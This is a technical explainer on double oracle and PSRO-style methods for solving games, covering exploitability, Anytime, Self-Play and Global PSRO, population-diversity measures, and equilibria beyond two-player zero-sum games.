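According to Zhang and Sandholm, double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of iterations to reach strong performance, even in games with far too many states to list. The bigger-number game suggests one reason. A run is slow there because the oracle always returns the best response, which is the next number in a long chain, although any larger number would also win. An oracle that returned a random winning number would skip most of the chain. Reinforcement learning doesn't choose among winning policies at random, but it doesn't tend to find the least useful one either. Starting from a reasonable policy also skips the beginning of the chain.

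"Strong performance" is a weaker standard than a small distance from equilibrium, though. In the largest games, nobody can compute exploitability exactly, and researchers may only have the resources for a few hundred iterations. In games where they can measure exploitability, convergence is not always fast. Even in Leduc poker, which has only six cards, the populations in Wang and colleagues' experiments grew to about 130 policies.

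## Why can the result get worse between iterations?

In the A-B-C game (B beats A by 1, C beats B by 10, A beats C by 1), double oracle's exploitability rose from 1 to 10 when B joined the population, because the restricted equilibrium put all the weight on B even though both players could still have played A.

Exploitability can keep rising for almost a whole run. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which each strategy beats only the one before it, by a margin that grows along the chain. With ten strategies, double oracle's exploitability rises at every iteration until the last. Runs in large games usually stop long before they converge, so the final mixture could be more exploitable than the first.

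### The least exploitable mixture

Suppose a player who has only A and B plays A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. An opponent then earns

with A: −(1 − p)

with B: p

with C: 10(1 − p) − p = 10 − 11p

The opponent never gains by playing A. As p rises, B earns more and C earns less, so the opponent's best payoff is lowest when B and C earn the same. That happens when p = 10 − 11p, or p = 5/6. The mixture (5/6, 1/6) has exploitability 5/6, which is slightly lower than that of A alone and far lower than the restricted equilibrium's 10.

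The population exploitability of A and B, meaning the lowest exploitability that any mixture over them can reach, is therefore 5/6. Population exploitability never rises as the population grows, because any old mixture can be kept by giving the new policy a weight of 0. It is zero exactly when some mixture over the population is an equilibrium of the full game. In the A-B-C run it falls from 1 to 5/6 to 0, even though the exploitability of the solver's mixture rises to 10 during the run.

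The restricted equilibrium can also be much more exploitable than the best available mixture in less contrived games. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, drew the payoffs of a 200-strategy game at random and compared mixtures over 30 populations of 3 to 13 strategies. On average, the restricted equilibrium was about twice as exploitable as the best available mixture. In one case it was 25 times as exploitable, and in another the two were equal.

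Finding the least exploitable mixture means solving a game in which one player is limited to the population and the opponent may use any policy. For A and B, that game is a table with two rows and three columns. In a large game, the opponent has too many policies to list, so *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) runs PSRO for the opponent only, adding responses one by one while the population stays fixed. The resulting estimate of exploitability tends to be too low, because the opponent's set includes only some of its possible policies.

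### Anytime PSRO

*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) introduced anytime double oracle, which trains against the least exploitable mixture and returns that mixture as the result. The mixture never becomes more exploitable between iterations, so a trainer can stop at any iteration. The algorithm ends at an equilibrium after at most as many iterations as there are policies.

In the A-B-C game, anytime double oracle has exploitability 1, 5/6 and 0 in its three iterations. In the second iteration, B and C are equally good responses to (5/6, 1/6), since each earns 5/6. B is already in the population, so adding it again would change nothing. The algorithm therefore always chooses a new policy when one is among the best responses, so it adds C.

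Exploitability that never rises may still fall very slowly. In the bigger-number game, where winning by exactly 1 counts double, the population {0} has exploitability 2 and {0, 1} has 4/3. After that, exploitability stays at 1 or above until the population includes the highest number, which takes as many iterations as in double oracle.

Anytime PSRO is the version for large games, where nobody can solve the game against an unrestricted opponent exactly. To find player 1's mixture, the algorithm gives all of player 1's policies equal weight and starts training a new opposing policy, the responder, by reinforcement learning. It then alternates between two steps:

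1. The responder trains for a short time against player 1's current mixture.
2. Player 1's weights shift towards the policies that do well against the responder, by a no-regret rule such as Hedge.

A similar loop finds player 2's mixture. At the end of the iteration, each responder joins the population of the player it represents. The number of training games is the same as in PSRO.

When the population is A and B with equal weights, the best response is C, which earns 4.5. A earns 1 against C while B loses 10, so the weight on A grows quickly. Once that weight passes 5/6, B becomes the best response. Against B, A loses 1 and B earns 0, so the weight on A slowly shrinks until C is the best response again. The mixture settles around (5/6, 1/6), with the responder choosing B about 11 times for every time it chooses C.

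With exact best responses, the error of this procedure is at most the average regret of the weights, which for Hedge shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. Suppose that each player's mixture comes within ε of the best worst-case payoff that the population allows. Exploitability is then at most ε above population exploitability. Since population exploitability never rises, exploitability can never climb more than ε above any earlier value, however long the run. (McAleer and colleagues give the bound as 2ε because they add the two players' gains.)

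The guarantee fails if the responder is weak. If it cannot learn C, the weights move to B, just as they do in double oracle with an equally weak oracle. The responder also has to adapt during training as the weights on the frozen policies change. In a tiny version of Battleship, Anytime PSRO's exploitability varied more than ordinary PSRO's, and in a five-card version of Goofspiel it fluctuated and ended high. McAleer and colleagues suspect that each iteration had too few rounds for the weights to settle.

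A simpler way to keep the result from getting worse is to remember the least exploitable equilibrium mixture found so far. In the A-B-C game, a trainer would keep A (exploitability 1) in the second iteration instead of switching to B. McAleer and colleagues tested this and found it only slightly worse than Anytime PSRO.

Bighashdel and colleagues also point out in their survey that population exploitability falls or stays level whichever solver built the population. Wanting a steady decline is therefore not enough reason to train against the least exploitable mixture, since a trainer could build the population with any solver and compute that mixture once, at the end. The case for Anytime PSRO also depends on its training target leading to more useful new policies. The evidence for this is mixed. In matrix games with 500 strategies and random payoffs, anytime double oracle did much better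 than double oracle. But in Wang and Wellman's 2023 experiments, the least exploitable mixture was a worse training target than a regularised equilibrium.

### Adding a policy that randomises

Best responses are usually deterministic, and some equilibria need many deterministic policies. McAleer and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors with 50 moves, all equally likely at equilibrium. Any method that adds only deterministic policies must find all 50 to reach that equilibrium, but a single policy that randomises equally over the moves would be enough.

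In general, the best policy to add is an equilibrium strategy of the full game, but finding one is the goal of the run. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) adds an approximation that takes little compute. It builds on Anytime PSRO and gives each player one extra policy, which trains against the opponent's responder. At the same time, that responder trains against the player's mixture, which includes the extra policy at a weight that changes along with the others. When the iteration ends, the player's population gains two policies: the player's own responder and the average of all versions of the extra policy.

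The average matters because the extra policy tends to cycle. Suppose the population contains only rock. The responder learns paper, so the extra policy learns scissors and gains weight. The responder then switches to rock, the extra policy to paper, the responder to scissors, and the extra policy to rock. Each version of the extra policy is easy to beat, but their average is close to playing each move a third of the time. To store the average, a trainer can save copies of the network during training and play a random one in each game, or train another network to imitate the average behaviour.

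The extra policy can learn from the responder's training games because off-policy reinforcement learning can use games that another policy played. The method therefore needs no more games than PSRO, although it needs computing time for the extra network.

McAleer and colleagues tested Self-Play PSRO in three settings:

- Matrix games, including the 50-move rock-paper-scissors, a 3 × 3 version of Hex and the payoff matrix of the final population of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II.
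- Small sequential games in which a table stores the value of each action. These were Leduc poker, with 9,457 states, the tiny Battleship game and four rounds of rock-paper-scissors.
- Liar's Dice, a slightly larger Battleship game and the four-round game again, this time with neural networks.

Self-Play PSRO reached a much lower exploitability than PSRO and Anytime PSRO early in training in all of these games, often from the first iteration. However, both versions of rock-paper-scissors favor its averaged policy, because playing at random is an equilibrium. McAleer and colleagues also tuned the number of training games and weight updates per iteration for Self-Play PSRO in Leduc poker, then used the same values for Anytime PSRO in all the table-based sequential games.

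In tests with neural networks, averaging the extra policy over training and continually adjusting the weights both helped. A variant that added only the last version of the extra policy still beat PSRO and Anytime PSRO, but by less than the full method. Using the restricted equilibrium instead of the adjusted weights reduced the gain by a similar amount, and exploitability then sometimes rose sharply in Battleship and the four-round game. In that variant, the responder trains against a fixed mixture, so it settles on one policy. The extra policy settles on a response to that policy, so its average over training is nearly deterministic.

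Late in a run, Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, and its exploitability can even rise slightly. The extra policy keeps changing while the algorithm learns the weights, which makes the right weights harder to find. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching to Anytime PSRO after some iterations, but they have no rule for when to switch.

### Choosing the policy that most improves the population

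Anytime PSRO finds the best mixture over the current population and then adds a response to it, without checking how much the response improves the population. Global PSRO, the 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, does check. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose several mixtures over the population. One is the restricted equilibrium, and the others are random.
2. Train a response to each mixture. These are the candidates.
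3. For each candidate, estimate what the population exploitability would be if the candidate joined, using the loop from Anytime PSRO.
4. Add the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the responder trained during its evaluation.

Rock-paper-scissors with a fourth policy that beats each of the others by 2/5 shows how this can help. Suppose the population contains rock and paper, and let r be the weight on rock. The best response depends on r as follows:

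| Weight on rock | Best response | Population exploitability after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Scissors | 0.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | The fourth policy | 0 |
| Above 0.4 | Paper | 0.4 |

The restricted equilibrium has r = 0, so double oracle adds scissors and needs another iteration to find the fourth policy. A random mixture has a 10% chance of falling in the middle range, so with 15 random mixtures there is a 79% chance that at least one does. In that case, the comparison in step 3 picks the fourth policy. Anytime double oracle would also find it here, because the least exploitable mixtures of rock and paper lie in the same range. A limited number of random mixtures can be enough because all the mixtures within a range have the same best response, as the table shows.

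Estimates of population exploitability can be too low if the responder has not trained for long enough. Global PSRO corrects for this with the score

score = e + (1 − w) · (e₀ − d)

where e is the candidate's estimate, w the weight of the new policy in the mixture found for it, e₀ the estimate for the old population, and d what the candidate's responder earns against the old population's mixture. If w is close to 0, the enlarged population is playing almost the same policies as before, so a sudden improvement is suspicious. Suppose e₀ is 0.30, e is 0.22, d is 0.20 and w is 0.1. The score is then 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.31, and the apparent improvement is gone.

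In Zhang and colleagues' 13-card Goofspiel test, Global PSRO used 16 candidates per round. One network produced all of them, and they shared the 2.4 million steps that ordinary PSRO spends on training a single policy. The evaluation took another 2.4 million steps. A round therefore cost about as much as two iterations of PSRO and also added two policies, so Global PSRO's lead does not come from having a larger population. The table shows estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs:

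| Method | 19.2 million steps | 38.4 million | 76.8 million | 96 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.251 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.203 | 0.191 |
| Shared network with alpha-rank | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.183 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.046 |

Anytime PSRO was well ahead of PSRO after 38.4 million steps but hardly improved after that, and PSRO had caught up by the end. Global PSRO finished at about a quarter of either method's value and about a third of the value of the next-best method, a version with a shared network.

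Global PSRO's estimated population exploitability rises from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps. True population exploitability cannot rise, so the estimates must be off by a few hundredths in places. In a game this size, the measurement relies on a trained responder. The final gap of almost 0.15 between Global PSRO and both PSRO and Anytime PSRO is much larger than these errors, though Global PSRO's final value of 0.046 is less certain.

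Global PSRO also had the lowest population exploitability in Liar's Dice, Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel. In Kuhn poker, however, PSRO with a Nash solver did about as well or slightly better. Kuhn poker is so small that the restricted game soon resembles the full game, so considering strategies outside the restricted game helps little.

Zhang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method in the four smaller games. Performance dropped most when the only candidate was the response to the restricted equilibrium, and when the algorithm chose among the candidates at random. Performance also dropped when they left out the correction to the estimates or drew the mixtures only from near the equilibrium. Replacing the estimates with exact population exploitability improved performance only modestly, so the estimates were good enough to rank the candidates in these games.

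The method is limited to two-player zero-sum games. With more players or other payoffs, finding the least exploitable mixture no longer reduces to a game between one restricted player and one unrestricted opponent, and the mixture becomes much harder to compute.

### How to compare populations

Many published learning curves measure each solver by its own mixture, so they do not separate the quality of the population from the quality of the weighting. Wang and colleagues found this practice in the 2017 PSRO paper, in Muller and colleagues' work on alpha-rank, and in the OpenSpiel code.

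A game with three policies illustrates the problem. Policy 3 beats policy 1 by 3, policy 2 beats policy 3 by 2, and policy 2 beats policy 1 by 0.1. Both algorithms start from policy 1 and add policy 3. Double oracle then adds policy 2, while fictitious play first adds policy 3 again. The resulting exploitabilities are:

| Iteration | Double oracle, own mixture | Fictitious play, own mixture | Double oracle, least exploitable mixture | Fictitious play, least exploitable mixture |
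|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.37 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

When each method is judged by its own mixture, fictitious play seems to be ahead in iteration 2, although both populations contain the same policies. It seems to improve in iteration 3, although it has found no new policy. In iteration 4, its population contains the equilibrium, policy 2, but its mixture is still far from that policy.

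Wang and colleagues found similar distortions in poker. In Kuhn poker, fictitious play's own mixture was still far from equilibrium after 100 iterations, while the restricted equilibrium of the same population improved much faster from about iteration 20. In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics seemed clearly better than double oracle when each used its own mixture. When they used projected replicator dynamics to choose the final mixture for each population, the two improved at similar rates at first and double oracle ended only slightly behind, so much of the apparent advantage of projected replicator dynamics had come from its better final mixture.

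Wang and colleagues recommend comparing populations by population exploitability, regardless of which solver built them. Where that takes too much computation, they suggest trying several solvers on all the populations, picking the one whose mixtures are least exploitable overall, and using it for every population. Using the same solver throughout can still give a misleading comparison if that solver evaluates populations poorly. In Leduc poker, for example, weighting all policies equally made double oracle's population appear to get worse over much of the run as it grew. They suspect that many of its later policies are good at exploiting one particular equilibrium and poor at poker in general. Such policies are useful in the population but weaken an equal mixture.

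Even these comparisons need best responses in the full game. When exact best responses are too hard to compute, researchers sometimes pool the policies from all their runs and count only deviations to policies in the pool. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, which can be much looser for some methods than for others. In a poker test where Wang and colleagues could check the true values, the pooled measure ranked fictitious play's mixtures as less exploitable when they were actually more exploitable.

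## Does a more diverse population help?

Global PSRO picks new policies by estimating how much each would reduce population exploitability, which takes extra training. Many methods use a simpler rule, rewarding each new policy for differing from the old ones. This addresses a common cause of stalled runs, new policies that play much like old ones. Such a policy enlarges the payoff matrix but gives the population no new ability, so an opponent with an unfamiliar style still beats it. It also wastes simulation. Going from 20 to 21 policies per player adds 41 matrix entries, which take roughly 320,000 games to estimate if every estimate has to be within 0.05.

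An exact best response that beats the restricted equilibrium cannot already be in the population. But reinforcement learning only approximates a best response, so it can return a near-copy of an existing policy. Random variation between training runs adds little variety. McAleer and colleagues trained several responses to the same mixture in parallel and found this only slightly better than training one.

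### Different policies with the same results

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a version of rock-paper-scissors that contains scissors twice:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Scissors 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Scissors 2** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two policies that always play scissors in rock-paper-scissors could be neural networks with completely different weights. In a longer game, two policies could even choose different moves and still get the same results. Balduzzi and colleagues call a policy redundant if its results match those of some mixture of the other policies. In a population that includes rock, paper and scissors, a policy that plays each move a third of the time is therefore also redundant.

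Redundant policies can distort the meta-strategy. If the population contains rock, paper and two copies of scissors, equal weights mean playing scissors half the time, and rock earns 1/4 per game against that mixture. A Nash solver avoids this by splitting scissors' usual weight of 1/3 between the two copies.

### The gamescape

Each row of the payoff matrix can be treated as a point, with one coordinate per opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues call the set of all mixtures of these points the gamescape:

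G = { Σ αᵢmᵢ : αᵢ ≥ 0, Σ αᵢ = 1 }

Here mᵢ is the payoff row of policy i and αᵢ is its weight. In rock-paper-scissors the gamescape is a triangle. A second copy of scissors adds a coordinate but leaves the triangle unchanged. If every result is the difference between two policies' ratings, the rows differ only by constants, so the gamescape is a line segment.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose enlarging the gamescape as a training goal, partly because they want populations that can also exploit weak opponents. In their disc game, a policy is a point in a disc, and policy v earns v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against policy w. The centre ties with every policy, so it is an equilibrium strategy. Three points evenly spaced on a circle around the centre beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, and an equal mixture of them also ties with every policy. PSRO with a Nash solver stops once it has three such points,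 however small the circle. A larger circle doesn't make the mixture harder to exploit, but its points can win more against weak opponents. Against an opponent at distance 0.5 from the centre, the winning member of the trio earns 0.22 if the trio is also at distance 0.5, and 0.43 if it is at distance 1.

### Effective diversity and rectified Nash

To avoid rewarding new ways of losing, Balduzzi and colleagues count only the policies in the restricted equilibrium and only their wins:

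d = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ · max(φ(i, j), 0)

Here pᵢ is the equilibrium weight of policy i, and φ(i, j) is its payoff against policy j. The effective diversity of rock-paper-scissors is 1/3, because there are three winning pairings and each contributes 1/3 × 1/3 × 1. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves it at 1/3. If one policy beats all the others, the effective diversity is 0.

Rectified Nash turns this measure into a training method in which each policy trains only against opponents it beats or ties. Balduzzi and colleagues chose this rather than training policies to fix their weaknesses, because training rock against paper makes it more like scissors, and doing the same for all three moves would shrink the gamescape.

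"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games" tested rectified Nash on Colonel Blotto with 10 coins and three areas, and on differentiable Lotto, in which players place servers on a plane to attract nine customers. Every algorithm had the same number of oracle calls. Final populations were compared by their equilibrium payoff when each side could mix over its own policies. Rectified Nash beat PSRO with a Nash solver, PSRO with equal weights and self-play over a wide range of oracle budgets. In Lotto, it was also the only method that enlarged the gamescape's area at every iteration. The Nash solver and equal weights performed about the same, and self-play came last. When self-play kept all its agents instead of just the latest, it still came last in Lotto but slightly beat the Nash solver and equal weights in Blotto.

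Comparing populations with each other can fail to reveal a weakness that none of them exploits. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth policy that beats each of the others by 2/5, rectified Nash stops without finding the fourth policy, which leaves it with such a weakness. Effective diversity is misleading here because adding the fourth policy lowers it from 1/3 to 0, even though exploitability falls from 2/5 to 0.

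The problem also appears in less contrived games. McAleer and colleagues found that rectified Nash rarely converged in random symmetric games with 60 policies and never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker. Muller and colleagues found that the method stopped improving early in Kuhn and Leduc poker, where its new policies did not make the population more varied overall. They caution that Balduzzi and colleagues designed it for symmetric games, and poker is not symmetric. However, McAleer and colleagues made Leduc poker symmetric by training one policy to play both seats, and rectified Nash still did badly.

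In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues argue against ignoring weak agents, because they can have niche skills and lead to stronger policies later. They also note that overcoming weaknesses mattered more than amplifying strengths in training StarCraft agents.

### How large does a population need to be?

How much variety a population needs may depend on how strong it already is. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) suggests picturing a game's policies stacked by strength, with the width at each height showing how many beat each other in cycles. Few policies lose to everything and few are close to perfect, so the stack is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top.

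The middle can be extremely wide because, in many games, players can make a long series of moves before the result is settled, and those moves can carry a message. We can therefore construct policies that announce an identity number through their early moves, read the opponent's number, and then win or lose on purpose according to a fixed table, which can contain any cycle. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits this way, so the game has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. Even noughts and crosses allows any win-loss table of 47 policies. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that asking agents to lose to some opponents is a poor way to create variety, because there are too many ways to lose that teach other agents nothing.

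A simplified game made of layers gives an estimate of the population size needed. Every policy beats all policies in lower layers, and cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose a trainer keeps a fixed number of policies and repeatedly replaces the oldest with one that beats all the current ones. The new policy cannot come from a lower layer or copy a current member. If the population is at least as large as the layer it has reached, it eventually contains the whole layer, and the next policy must come from a higher one. For a rock-paper-scissors layer, this condition guarantees that three policies are enough, though two would also work because no move beats both rock and paper. Above the widest layer, the required size falls as the agents get stronger, so a run that starts from a good policy needs less variety.

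Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on nine real games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they built about 1,000 agents from search programs of varying strength, some of which tried to lose. Real games have no clean layers, so they grouped the agents into clusters. The first cluster contains the policies in the equilibrium mixture, the second contains those in the equilibrium mixture of the remaining policies, and so on. The clusters were largest at medium strength. In training, small populations cycled, but above a critical size almost all runs reached the best agents, even though the oracle always returned the weakest agent that beat the population on average.

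The disc game and Blotto, which were not designed for human players, did not fit the pattern. In the disc game no population size prevented cycling, and in Blotto the clusters kept growing towards the top. Balduzzi and colleagues had used both games to study rectified Nash, so their results may overstate how much variety strong players need in games like chess. Cluster size is also only a rough guide to the population size needed. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found in real-world data that the smallest population that converged did not always match the largest cluster. One reason is that a full cluster need not include a full layer.

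### Measuring diversity by results

Most later methods add a diversity term to the training objective:

payoff against the meta-strategy + λ · diversity of the new policy

The weight λ determines how much payoff the new policy may give up in order to be different.

Perez Nieves and colleagues measure diversity with a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that favours dissimilar items. It comes from physics, where it describes particles that repel each other. Let M be the payoff matrix and L = MMᵀ, so that each entry of L compares two policies' payoff rows. The process draws a subset with probability proportional to the determinant of that subset's part of L. If two policies have identical rows, the determinant of any subset containing both is zero, so the process never draws them together. Diversity is the expected number of policies drawn:

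Div = Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹) = Σ λₖ / (1 + λₖ)

where I is the identity matrix and the λₖ are the eigenvalues of L. For rock-paper-scissors these are 3, 3 and 0, so diversity is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. If one player adds a second copy of scissors, the eigenvalues are 5, 3, 0 and 0, and diversity rises to about 1.58. The measure therefore gives a small reward for a policy that leaves the gamescape unchanged.

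Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that maximising their diversity measure enlarges the gamescape. In tens of games with strong cycles, their methods were at least as hard to exploit as earlier PSRO solvers, and usually harder. But the version for PSRO relies on evolutionary updates and doesn't scale to reinforcement learning.

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* defines response diversity as the squared distance from the new policy's payoff row, a, to the gamescape:

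RD = min ‖Aᵀβ − a‖²

where A is the payoff matrix and the minimum runs over all mixtures β of the old policies. The method trains the policy once, estimates which changes to its results would increase this distance, and then trains it further against a mixture of opponents shifted accordingly.

Distance from old results does not tell good results from bad ones. Suppose the population contains rock and paper, and the full game also has scissors, the fourth policy from above and a policy that resigns immediately:

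| New policy | Payoff against rock | Payoff against paper | Response diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Resigning | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Fourth policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The fourth policy solves the game but has the lowest score, half the score for resigning. The payoff term in the training objective penalizes resigning, so a small λ limits the harm.

### Measuring diversity by behaviour

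Behavioural diversity, the second measure from the same 2021 paper, compares what policies do. The occupancy measure ρ gives the frequency with which each situation and action occur when two strategies play each other. With σ₁ and σ₂ as the meta-strategies and π′ as player 1's new policy, behavioural diversity is

BD = D(ρ(π′, σ₂) ‖ ρ(σ₁, σ₂))

where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In a one-move game this reduces to comparing the probabilities of the moves. In larger games, exact occupancy measures are too hard to compute, so the method trains a neural network to predict the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network, using only situations and actions that the old mixture produces. Prediction errors tend to be larger for unfamiliar situations and actions, so the new policy receives the error as extra reward.

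The full method combines the two measures, each with its own weight. It reached the lowest exploitability in a matrix game and in the non-transitive mixture game, where each policy is a point on a plane with seven humps. It also had the largest goal difference against opponents of various levels in the Google Research Football simulator.

### Why a larger gamescape may not help

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing population exploitability. One of their counterexamples is a symmetric game with five policies, in which C and D draw and the other pairings end as follows:

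| Policy | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | none | C by 0.5, B and D by 1, E by 4 |
| **B** | C by 0.5, A by 1 | D by 1, E by 4 |
| **C** | A by 0.5, E by 4 | B by 0.5 |
| **D** | A and B by 1 | E by 4 |
| **E** | A, B and D by 4 | C by 4 |

Suppose the population contains A and B. E beats both by 4, so population exploitability is 4. The possible additions compare as follows:

| New policy | Payoffs against A and B | Response diversity | Population exploitability afterwards |
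|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| D | 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 4, 4 | 25 | 1.88 |

C beats E, the opponent that threatens the population most, but the gamescape doesn't show this because it contains only results against policies that the run has already found. C looks redundant there because its payoffs are exactly the average of A's and B's. Adding D enlarges the gamescape but leaves the population just as exploitable, because E also beats D by 4. Adding E, the best response to the restricted equilibrium, helps less than adding C.

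Yao and colleagues also argue that, without careful tuning, enlarging the gamescape encourages a policy to lose on purpose because losing produces unusual payoffs. They suspect this is why the combined 2021 method switches on its gamescape term only late in training.

### The policy hull

Yao and colleagues instead measure diversity among the policies themselves. Their policy hull is the set of all mixtures of the population's policies, whatever their payoffs. The new policy maximises

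u(π, σ₂) + λ · min E[KL(π(s) ‖ π′(s))]

where u is player 1's payoff, the minimum runs over every policy π′ in the hull, and the average covers the situations s that π encounters against the frozen opponent. The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action a:

KL(π(s) ‖ π′(s)) = Σ π(a | s) · log(π(a | s) / π′(a | s))

The distance between two policies is zero if their probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. In practice, the algorithm samples some policies from the hull and uses the smallest distance it finds. In Leduc poker, this calculation took 7.9% of the running time.

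If the algorithm, called PSD-PSRO, optimises its objective exactly, it has found an equilibrium when it can no longer enlarge the hull. If a player has a better response to the restricted equilibrium, that response lies outside the hull. It earns more than every policy inside and also has a larger distance, since policies inside have distance zero. The best choice is therefore outside the hull, and the run continues. This does not prove that the run ever stops. The new policies may randomise, so there are infinitely many possible ones and double oracle's counting argument does not apply.

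Yao and colleagues also argue that enlarging the hull reduces population exploitability, but their proof shows only that exploitability cannot increase. In the example above, adding D enlarges the hull because D isn't a mixture of A and B, yet population exploitability stays at 4. Measuring diversity by the policy hull therefore avoids treating a useful policy like C as redundant, but it doesn't show which new policies are useful.

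The method beat PSRO and earlier diversity methods in experiments. It lowered both exploitability and population exploitability more effectively than its competitors on a payoff matrix of 888 StarCraft II policies and in Leduc poker. In eight-card Goofspiel, its final mixture won 57.8% of games against PSRO's, 63.0% against Pipeline PSRO's and 64.2% against rectified Nash's.

The weight λ matters a lot. The next table shows the final exploitability in Leduc poker, averaged over three runs, where a weight of 0 is ordinary PSRO:

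| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

Diversity reward weights from 0.1 to 2 all helped, but a weight of 5 was worse than no diversity reward. In the non-transitive mixture game, the best weight reduced exploitability from 0.409 to 0.017, and even a weight of 50 reduced it to 0.082. Yao and colleagues have no rule for choosing the weight in a new game.

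Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adopt this criticism of the gamescape in *Simulation-Free PSRO*. They favour behavioural measures because of it and because such measures don't need a payoff matrix, so a trainer can use them in versions of PSRO that skip the simulated games between old policies.

### Diversity compared with direct selection

Zhang and colleagues included PSD-PSRO in their 13-card Goofspiel test and combined it with four meta-strategy solvers. The table shows how much the diversity reward changed estimated population exploitability compared with PSRO using the same solver. Negative numbers are improvements.

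| Solver | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | +0.091 | +0.051 | +0.018 |
| Alpha-rank | +0.140 | +0.063 | −0.018 |
| Uniform | +0.054 | +0.004 | −0.081 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | +0.072 | +0.064 | −0.057 |

The novelty reward made every solver worse early in the run, and they were all still worse with it at the halfway point. This is probably because almost any good response is new to a small population, so giving up payoff for extra novelty gains little. By the end, the reward clearly helped the uniform solver and projected replicator dynamics. The final differences for Nash and alpha-rank were smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

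The best final result with the diversity reward was 0.149, much worse than Global PSRO's 0.046 (lower is better). Global PSRO also beat PSD-PSRO in Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding a diversity reward to Global PSRO's candidate training, with each candidate's weight drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. This improved results overall, most of all in Leduc poker, but the gains in other games were smaller or inconsistent. Global PSRO can reject a candidate whose novelty does not help, whereas PSD-PSRO adds whatever policy its objective produces. Diversity therefore seems more useful for proposing policies than for deciding which ones to keep.

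## What changes with more than two players or shared interests?

Most of the guarantees so far require a game with two players whose payoffs add up to zero. Traffic, negotiation and team sports don't fit that description. In games like these, reaching an equilibrium may not be enough, because some equilibria are much better for the players than others.

### What two-player zero-sum games give for free

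In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same payoffs, so the game has a single value. The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, so is (x, y′). A player can therefore use an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has chosen. Linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly.

A game between two drivers at a crossroads has none of the first two properties. Each driver goes or waits. A crash costs both drivers 10, crossing alone earns 1, and waiting earns 0:

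| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11, so that going and waiting both earn 0 on average. The drivers both wait 83% of the time and crash 0.8% of the time. NashConv is 0 in all three equilibria, although the drivers earn a total of 1 in each of the first two and an average total of 0 in the third.

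The equilibria are not interchangeable either. Suppose one PSRO run ends with driver 1 going and driver 2 waiting, and another ends with driver 2 going and driver 1 waiting. If driver 1 from the first run meets driver 2 from the second, both go and they crash every time, although each is playing its part of an exact equilibrium. The starting policies can determine which equilibrium a run finds. A run that starts with driver 1 going and driver 2 waiting stops immediately, because neither driver has a better response.

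Finding an equilibrium is also hard, and no known algorithm does it quickly for every game outside the two-player zero-sum case. Having zero-sum payoffs doesn't make the problem easier with three players, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when you add a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) uses the hardness of such games to point out that computing an equilibrium can be difficult even when every equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total payoff.

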